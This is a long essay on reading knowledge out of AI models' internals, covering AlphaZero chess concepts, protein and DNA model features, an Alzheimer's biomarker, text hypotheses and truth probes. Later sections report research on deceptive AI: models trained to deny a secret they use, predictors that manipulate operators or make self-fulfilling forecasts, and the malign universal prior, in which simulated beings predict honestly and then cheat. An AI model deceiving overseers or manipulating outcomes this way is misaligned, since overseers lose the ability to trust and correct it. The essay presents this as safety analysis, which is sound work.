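Kim, who worked on the probing study, thinks interpretability researchers have spent too long looking for what they already know. She writes H for the concepts people have and M for those machines have. Most research looks at the overlap, but she is more interested in M − H, the concepts only machines have. Her example is move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Players can explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but can't generalise from it.

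Kim compares the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and falls somewhere between liking and love. An English speaker can't fully understand it without learning a good deal about Korean culture, and she thinks people will similarly have to learn new concepts before they can communicate well with machines. She expects that understanding more of M − H will better prepare people for unexpected and dangerous behaviour, which is likely to come from there, and that they could also learn from machines in medicine and science.

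A member of Kim's audience objected that however much people learn, the part they haven't learned might still contain concepts that matter for safety. Kim agreed that the gap will never close. She said some of M may be beyond human intelligence, so people have to choose what to study. This is a serious limit if the aim is to verify that a model is safe. It matters less for microscope AI, since a doctor can benefit from one new idea about a disease without understanding the rest of the network.

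### Finding a concept without a label

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues tried to extract some of the chess knowledge that AlphaZero encodes and humans lack (M − H), and to teach it to grandmasters. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The researchers first looked for positions likely to require advanced knowledge. They compared the finished AlphaZero with an earlier version rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale of playing strength, and kept 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games against itself where the two versions preferred different moves. The earlier version was already very strong, so AlphaZero must have learned what decides these positions late in its training.

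For each position, the tree search supplies a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers the good line because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activation space. The activations should then reach further along v in the good line than in the bad ones. To find v, they solved this problem:

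minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and every rejected line j

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for those at the same step of rejected line j. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. If a plan is meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

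As written, the problem has the useless solution v = 0, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. The constraints must also include a margin, for example by requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1. Suppose a layer has three activations, and their values on the good line minus those on the bad line are (2, 0, 1) at the first step and (1, −0.5, 0.2) at the second. The vectors (1, 0, 0), with margins of 2 and 1, and (1, 0, 1), with margins of 3 and 1.2, both satisfy the constraints. The entries of (1, 0, 0) add up to 1 instead of 2, so the optimisation returns that vector, which uses only the first activation.

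Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that already had labels. They found vectors from one set of positions and tested whether the inequalities held on new ones. At one late layer, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts, compared with about 50% by chance. Adding the vector for a strategic theme to the activations could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence that the network uses some of these directions, though only for concepts people already had.

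### Two filters

The late layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each. With so many activations, the optimisation can easily find a vector that satisfies the constraints from one position but means nothing in any other. The researchers therefore needed a way to discard most of the vectors they found.

The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but apparently didn't know the concept, since it chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more. This stage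 removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. At the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's positions covered 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, using either AlphaZero's or the human ones. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

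The novelty score measures novelty only indirectly. A pattern might fit AlphaZero's games better than human games even though some grandmasters know it, because they rarely get to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any complicated idea is related to a familiar one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, working at home in three phases. In the first phase, they had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which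 concept a puzzle belonged to.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. If a player found the move but gave the wrong reasons for it, Schut and colleagues marked it as incorrect. All four players improved:

| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

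One of the successful concepts involves an odd bishop move. The grandmaster wanted to place White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points of material for six by the usual count, and still stand better. If the pawn were still on its original square, the sacrifice would lose.

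Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The lesson didn't always work. For another concept, giving up material in exchange for space, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but later rejected the right move in a new puzzle because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

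### What the players may have learned

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed for statistical conclusions. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The 13 gains are all whole numbers, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, and any such set with that average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. If the standard error were 0.32, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance. A cruder test that counts only the eight rises and two falls is less convincing, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

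A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of players. The student networks had one, since some of them trained on random positions. A similar control for the grandmasters would have been to show some of them AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles before the final test. Without it, the study can't separate the effect of learning a particular concept from the effect of practising on good puzzles.

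The players could also have learned AlphaZero's general style. Its moves tend to favor space and active pieces over material, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other. A grandmaster who noticed this could match its moves more often on almost any puzzle. Schut and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the lesson primed players to look for counterintuitive moves, but reply that players this strong look for such moves anyway.

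That reply is somewhat persuasive, especially for Kramnik, who had helped write the earlier study of AlphaZero and must have known its style. But training the network students on one concept's positions also made them better at random positions, though by a smaller amount. The puzzles therefore taught those students something general as well as something specific, and they may have done the same for the grandmasters.

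Kim considers the improvement remarkable because coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new thing. But this could also count against her interpretation. If new ideas take that long to learn, an hour with AlphaZero's lines may be more likely to have taught the players its general preferences than three or four new concepts.

Even if they learned the concepts, they learned them from AlphaZero's moves, just as Filan's go players learned from the moves of go programs. Researchers used the network's internals only to choose the positions. To test how much this helped, researchers could give other players puzzles chosen without concept vectors, for instance from positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagree. If those players improved just as much, there would have been no need to look inside the network. The student networks learned less from random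 positions, which suggests that the vectors do help, but random positions are a weaker baseline than hard ones.

Nobody has managed to put the extracted concepts fully into words, either. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop move as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, and admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. They also built a graph linking the new concepts to labelled ones, in which this concept was connected most strongly to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their preprint reports that the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is weak evidence of what a concept means. Grandmasters can manage without a definition because they are used to learning from examples, but doctors in the hospital case would want to know what the network had found before they changed anyone's treatment.

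Some of what AlphaZero has learned isn't useful to people. In one drawn position, playing Black, it made a move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" for a person playing against other people, because Black could have kept playing without any risk and waited for White to make a mistake. AlphaZero had learned by playing an equally strong opponent, against which every drawing move is worth the same, so its training didn't favor waiting.

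## What has been learned from the insides of scientific and language models

Biologists can compare what they find inside a model with large databases of known facts about proteins and genomes. This makes it fairly easy to confirm that a model has learned something people already know, but new findings still need tests in a laboratory or on new patients.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. ESM-2 is a model that learned to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, which the autoencoders expanded into 10,240 features.

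Simon and Zou found these features without labels, then compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that marks things like binding sites on known proteins. They scored each match by combining precision P, the share of the feature's activations that fall on the concept, with recall R, the share of the concept that the feature detects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall was calculated by domain, a functional unit that can contain hundreds of amino acids. One feature, for example, activates on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in those domains, so calculating recall by amino acid would give an F1 of about 0.02. Because the feature finds every such domain in the test set, its recall by domain and its F1 are both 1.

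Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. Much of this gap exists because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. At best, about 25% of features and 14% of neurons matched a concept. The range of concepts is better evidence that the autoencoders helped, since the features covered 143 concepts and the neurons only 15.

Counting recall by domain is lenient, because a feature can reach full recall by activating on just one amino acid in each domain. But Simon and Zou also trained autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, and none of the resulting features matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched individual amino acids. The matches to biological concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned. Simon and Zou also strengthened features that respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it recurs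 at every third position. Doing this at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another three positions later, so these features affect its predictions.

Most of these findings are rediscoveries. Any new discoveries would be among the more than 80% of features that match no Swiss-Prot concept. Many functional patterns could still be undiscovered, since the main database of short functional patterns in proteins listed only about 350 as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

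Simon and Zou describe a feature that activated strongly only on proteins labeled as having a pattern called the Nudix box, with one exception. A second database, InterPro, already recorded the pattern in that unlabeled protein, so the prediction was confirmed but not new. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. This prediction may be new, but nobody had tested it in the laboratory when the preprint appeared.

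*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports similar results for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The model's features matched known causes of heat resistance and suggested other amino acids that might contribute to it. Experts still had to interpret each feature by hand.

### Genomes

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. It learned to predict the next nucleotide, or letter, in a DNA sequence. According to the model card *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, its training data contained more than 9 trillion nucleotides. The interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on several of the model's layers and concentrated on layer 26, which seemed to have the most interesting features (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). Some features marked DNA that codes for proteins,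 while others marked stretches that code for a helix or a sheet in the folded protein.

Goodfire validated the features much as Simon and Zou had, by matching them to existing annotations. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets people browse features that correspond to known concepts, ranked by how well they match. This is a sensible way to show that the features mean something, but it puts any feature for an undiscovered concept at the bottom of the list or leaves it out.

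*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) has since independently tested one feature, which responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. The test used 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places.

Each method's score is its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. Evo 2's prophage feature scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an established tool, scored about 0.79. A much smaller DNA model with 110 million parameters also beat the feature, at 0.658. Evo 2 had learned a good deal about prophages without labeled examples, but a biologist who wants to find prophages has better options. However, the most accurate established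 tools look for similarities to known viral genes and can miss unfamiliar viruses.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from the published annotations. Their DNA models flagged 305 unlisted regions, and 22 of these looked likely to be viral on manual review. These are plausible discoveries, but they came from classifiers trained to recognise viral DNA, so people already had the concept.

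Goodfire later reported a more striking result, that the distances between Evo 2's activations for different species follow the evolutionary tree. But related species have similar DNA, so a network could produce this pattern just by giving similar sequences similar activations. Goodfire tried to separate evolutionary history from sequence similarity, but a more complicated kind of similarity might still explain the result.

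### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The closest real counterpart to the hospital example is Goodfire's early 2026 study, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned to predict human DNA sequences and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Its training data included DNA fragments that circulate in the blood.

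Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's internal representations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes could read both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment from the last layer. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work had linked the disease to methylation.

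The researchers tested the idea without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. A simple statistical model using those 11 got an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similar models got 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

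Gradients and correlations are imperfect evidence that Pleiades uses fragment length, since the nine features might represent something else that varies with it. In the second step, researchers measure length directly in the blood samples, so they can test whether it predicts the disease even if they misread the network.

The result could also be luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the true value could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly. But those pairs reuse the same 25 people, so a few unusual samples could change the result considerably. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps heavily with the one for length. Combining all three kinds of measurement raised the AUROC to 0.84,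 but Goodfire tried several combinations on the same 25 people, so the best score is probably somewhat too high.

Even a real difference in fragment length might have nothing to do with the disease. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the DNA might break down differently. A network trained on those samples would learn the difference because it helps with diagnosis, and an accurate interpretation of the network would reveal an effect of storage. The separate study reduces this risk, because the artefact would appear there only if that study had the same flaw. Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect such a confounder and that only further experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

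Goodfire also tested its final classifier on data on Parkinson's disease, where it got an AUROC of 0.51. The company takes this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's. The classifier could also have failed on Parkinson's patients because it had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's data.

It is unclear whether anyone needed to look inside Pleiades to find this signal. Researchers already use fragment length to detect cancer, and it is easy to measure. A statistician who included it among the candidates could have run the same analysis and got the same 0.78. Goodfire claims only that interpretability helps researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first. To check this, one team could choose signals with access to the model while another chose them from the data and the scientific literature, and both could test their choices on new patients. Without such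 a comparison, it is hard to know how much time researchers saved by looking inside the network.

Goodfire describes the use of fragment length for Alzheimer's as new, because nobody had studied it systematically. For now it is a promising hypothesis, and validation on larger groups is under way. If the results confirm it, doctors will have learned something useful from a model's internals, even though fragment length was already a familiar measurement.

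### When simple statistics do better

Researchers have also compared models' internals with simple statistics in the study of gene regulation. Some hoped to learn which genes regulate which others from scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. The models' attention weights control how much information about one gene goes into the processing of another, and the researchers treated a strong weight as a sign of a regulatory link.

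Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested Geneformer's attention weights against experiments that suppress one gene at a time and record which others change. The weights predicted the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.70, and ordinary correlations between genes did equally well. A gene's variance, meaning how much its activity differs from cell to cell, scored 0.88, even though variance doesn't depend on which gene was suppressed. It probably predicts well because genes that vary a lot tend to change in any experiment.

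To test whether attention still held extra information, Kendiukhov added it to a model that already used each gene's variance, average activity and frequency of zero readings. The AUROC fell slightly from 0.895. He also disabled the 50 attention heads (the separate units that compute attention weights) that best matched known regulatory links. This had no significant effect on Geneformer's ability to predict the experimental results, whereas disabling 20 random heads reduced it slightly.

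In a second type of cell, attention clearly beat correlation, by 0.75 to 0.66, but variance scored 0.87, so the same simple explanation applied. A researcher who compared attention only with correlation might have concluded that Geneformer had learned something about regulation. Whether a model appears to contain new knowledge can therefore depend on the comparison used.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the same two models and matches between 29% and 59% of the resulting features to known biology. But when the features were compared with gene-suppression experiments, only 6.2% of the responses were specific to the suppressed gene's regulatory role. The models had mostly learned which genes are active together. Microscope AI is therefore limited by what the model has learned as well as by the tools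 used to examine it. The study suggests training future models on experiments that change gene activity.

### Hypotheses from text

Text is easier to check, because people can read it and decide whether a concept is present. HypotheSAEs, a method that Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for concepts that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a news headline. It has three steps, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out:

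1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and a sparse autoencoder turns the embedding into a list of feature strengths.
2. A statistical method selects the few features that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero.
3. Another language model reads texts that activate a selected feature strongly and texts that don't activate it at all, then describes the difference in words.

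If the texts for one feature all mention protests, the hypothesis might be that headlines about protests get more clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or prompting a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

The language model supplies a vocabulary of concepts, and ordinary statistical analysis of the headlines and clicks relates those concepts to what people click on, so the model doesn't need to contain that information already. This makes the method safer to rely on than reading a fact directly from a network, but further from microscope AI, where the knowledge itself comes from the model.

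Validation is also simpler, because once researchers have a hypothesis in words, they can label new headlines for the concept and check whether its presence predicts clicks. They no longer need the autoencoder, so it matters little if the original feature missed some headlines about protests.

Researchers need to guard against chance findings. If they test 10,000 useless features at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will appear significant. If they instead choose 20 using one set of headlines and test only those on another set, they should expect about one false positive. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates hypotheses on a large scale and controls for chance findings with formal tests designed for many hypotheses.

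A hypothesis can pass these tests and still mislead. One autoencoder trained on speeches from the US Congress had a feature for North Dakota. Such a feature could predict a speaker's party because of whom the state elected, which would reveal little about how the parties use language. The 2026 version of the method lets researchers specify background variables, such as the speaker's state, and look for features that are still predictive after accounting for them. This works only for variables that researchers think of and can measure.

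### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use HypotheSAEs to explain why sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on a language model's activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than autoencoders at making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on autoencoders after results like these.

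Both tests used a concept chosen beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are much more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they provide a long but manageable list of candidates. Any information lost in the autoencoder directly worsens a classifier for a known concept. But in a search for unknown concepts, researchers can check each candidate afterwards and discard the bad ones.

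This is a convincing account of why the same tool can fail at one job and succeed at another. But it comes partly from the developers of HypotheSAEs, and they drew the distinction after seeing the results. They accept that autoencoders may prove useful for known concepts too, and cite some encouraging results.

They also use "unknown" in a weaker sense than Kim's idea of concepts that only machines have. They count a concept as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. "Surprise" would qualify if nobody had expected it to predict clicks. Such discoveries can be valuable, as fragment length might be, but they don't show that autoencoders can explain concepts people have never had. Explaining such concepts with HypotheSAEs would be difficult anyway, because its third step requires a short description in ordinary language.

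The approach has found some unexpected things about AI itself. Peng and colleagues cite a study of data used to train language models, in which people choose between two answers from a model. Autoencoder features showed that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar method to differences between language models. Its hypotheses range from how often a model ends by offering more help to whether its answers contain corrupted characters. The corrupted characters are a real difference but probably come from a technical fault, so even a correct hypothesis may not interest researchers.

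### Looking for what a model takes to be true

Finding a concept in a language model doesn't show that the model treats a claim involving it as true. Language models learn from text full of mistakes, fiction and disagreements, so they have to represent what people would write as well as what is correct. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

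Their method trains a probe without telling it which answers are correct. For each question, researchers give the model two versions, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". The probe reads the activations and assigns each version a probability of being true, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Since exactly one answer should be true, the two probabilities should add up to 1, and training minimises

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

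The first term penalises inconsistent answers. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The researchers also normalise the activations for the two versions separately, so the probe can't just detect the word "yes".

This was an appealing idea for microscope AI because it might have worked on questions whose answers nobody knows. But many properties besides truth are consistent in this way. Suppose a text includes the opinion of a character called Alice, who thinks the answer is "yes". She would agree with the "yes" version and disagree with the other, so a probe that detects her opinion can get the same loss of 0.01 as one that detects the truth.

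In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinions to the text and found that the probes often learned to predict those opinions instead of the correct answers. They also proved that the loss doesn't favour knowledge over other features with the same consistency. The probe tends to find whichever of these features is most prominent in the activations. Researchers can notice the mistake when they know the right answers, which is when they need the probe least.

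Later work made the problem easier to measure by giving models secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model answered as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested which techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. Reading the models' internals, including with sparse autoencoders, helped in some cases. But in most of their settings, the best method was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often made it reveal the secret.

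## Danger while a model meant only for reading is being trained

Microscope AI avoids the risks of deploying a model, since people never let the model act. But they still have to train it, and it may become very capable during training, before anyone has finished reading it. Choosing not to deploy the model can't undo any harm done by then.

In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Gurkenglas thought a microscope AI could be useful even if it had bad goals. An accurate world model helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will build one whatever its goals, and people can then read it. For safety, Gurkenglas recommended giving the system as little information as possible while extracting as much as possible. One could train a system only on an abstract game, such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they play, and study it to learn about AI design. A system that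 knew almost nothing about humans couldn't tailor an attack to them, although Gurkenglas accepted that it might work out the laws of physics and guess why somebody was running it.

Byrnes replied that such a system might be safer but would be much less useful, because it wouldn't understand the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Ofer concluded that developers should use only safe training procedures for microscopes, instead of training arbitrarily capable models and relying on restraint afterwards. Byrnes considered it an open question whether a safe procedure exists, but was fairly hopeful. He had proposed in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* that systems trained to predict hidden parts of their data could become safe, unambitious oracles under certain constraints. Olah and Hubinger thought that training predictors is less risky than training agents by reinforcement learning, in which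 a system learns from rewards for its actions.

The main reason for optimism is that a predictor can affect very little during offline training, where the dataset is fixed in advance. The training program uses each prediction only to adjust the weights, then discards it. No output operates a machine or changes which text comes next. Anyone who argues that the model could cause harm during training has to explain how it could do so despite these limits.

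### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a predictor announces the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the 95% forecast leaves less uncertainty about the outcome. The usual penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which averages 0.20 for the 95% forecast and 0.33 for the 10% one. A system that searched for the forecast with the lowest penalty would therefore announce 95% and cause the bank run.

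Self-fulfilling forecasts are already a practical problem. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that predictive systems that steer the world in this way place new responsibilities on developers and regulators. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored them in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a prediction machine. A machine can settle on self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them if people keep acting on its forecasts and training keeps correcting it towards what happened.

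Byrnes (2019) asked in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* whether this could happen to a system trained only to fill in missing data. He calls an environment interactive if the system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Suppose researchers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whatever it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and those about hematite are clear, the model might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow would be easier to predict, even if it assigns pyrite a higher probability of being correct.

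This would be a mistake in handling probabilities. Suppose the model gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4. 100 different articles could follow "pyrite", each with probability 0.01, and ten could follow "hematite", each with probability 0.1. A system that looks for the single most likely continuation compares 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 with 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and chooses hematite. But adding up the probabilities of all the articles for each material still gives 0.6 for pyrite and 0.4 for hematite. A commenter called interstice pointed out the error and recommended sampling from the model's probabilities instead of picking the most likely sequence. Byrnes agreed that the reasoning was illogical, but thought a system that relied on heuristics might still make the mistake, as people do.

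interstice also argued that gradient descent would discourage manipulation. It moves the weights towards the word that actually came next and gives no credit for making later words easier to predict. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.5, then shifts nine-tenths of its probability to a manipulative message. The right word is left with 0.05, and the loss on it rises from 0.69 to 3.0. In offline training the model can't earn this back later, because the text that follows is the same whatever it outputs.

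Byrnes had made much the same argument a few weeks earlier. He still worried that manipulation could be a side effect of habits that training does reward. A good predictor works out the wider context, much as a television viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can predict the next few minutes, not just the next frame. It also looks for patterns in all the information it has, which might include information about its own processing. A model with both habits might learn that its outputs have effects, and mistakenly let those effects influence which context it rates as likely.

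For a fixed dataset, interstice's argument is stronger. The side effect Byrnes describes would make predictions worse, so training should remove it wherever it shows up often enough to matter. It could survive in situations that training rarely covers, but someone would still have to act on the model's output for it to have any effect.

### Keeping the training sealed

Byrnes doesn't think a fixed dataset is enough to rule out interaction, because a model might affect its surroundings by accident if someone watches its predictions during training and reacts to them. In his example, the model "predicts" a plea for help from a being that is trapped in a computer chip and demands an input of zeros. If an operator gives in, the data that follows is very easy to predict.

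Developers can limit what a model learns from such interactions. Besides fixing the data in advance, they could reset the network to an earlier state after any output, before giving it inputs that depend on that output. Byrnes considers this the easy part. A model that knows a lot about computers might reason, without any interaction, that it is an AI and that AIs have operators. He likes the idea of isolating the world model from information about how it is created and run, but couldn't say exactly what that would involve.

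Even a model without self-awareness could make self-fulfilling predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* points out that the model's picture of the world only has to include a forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true. If the model keeps revising its forecast until the result seems plausible, the inclusion of that forecaster could lead it to a self-fulfilling one.

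Byrnes also suggested, half joking, that developers could bury the computer in a bunker and train the model under homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. When training ended, they would cut the power, dig up the computer and inspect the model. The plan is extravagant, but it doesn't depend on controlling what the model believes. A less extreme version would disconnect the training computers from outside networks and forbid staff to read or act on predictions until training ended.

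Agents that use tools are harder to isolate, because they have to reach things outside the network to do their work. An offline predictor has no tools, and training doesn't reward it for completing tasks. A microscope could lose this advantage if its developers connected it to a search engine to fetch more data during training.

### The malign universal prior

Hubinger raises a stranger possibility, that prediction itself becomes dangerous as it approaches perfection. The argument comes from a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains it in detail. It concerns an idealised method of prediction called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The probability of some data x depends on the total weight of all the programs p that print x:

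M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 20 bits shorter than another counts about a million times as much. To predict what follows 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011). The programs' running time makes no difference.

Some short programs simulate universes. One candidate is Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule determines which cells on a grid are alive at each step. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, along with a place in it from which to read the output. Those beings might realise that their universe contributes to predictions made elsewhere. They could then simulate universes like ours, look for someone using the universal prior to make an important decision, and output the data that this person has seen. When the decision came, they would change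 the output to suit their aims. No one could detect them from past data, because they would have predicted all of it correctly.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and later cheats doesn't have to be longer than one that only predicts honestly. The beings themselves decide to cheat, so the cheating isn't written into the program and adds no length.

An honest program does need bits to specify whose observations it is predicting. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why this could favour the simulators. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that its data comes from someone making predictions. Under that prior, the data might come from inside a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify an inhabited planet and a decision-maker there. Beings who want to influence decisions would simulate only decision-makers,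 so their program needs no extra bits for most of that information. Wyeth had previously dismissed the malign prior argument, but this reasoning persuaded him that it contains no obvious logical error.

He still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, because so much would have to be true for it to be malign. The other universe must be simple, and life must evolve in it fairly quickly. The beings must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals trying the same thing. Our universe must be computable, and people in it must be able to reason about the simulators. Wyeth adds that the simulation hypothesis loses probability as important moments pass without interference, though perhaps too slowly to help for many years.

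*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* disputes a different step. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. The post argues that they could only study people who use some practical substitute, which would favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to simulate a whole universe before it gives an answer would then have little weight. In the comments, a critic replied that the beings don't need to simulate everything, just as an expert on a government panel can guess how officials choose whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government.

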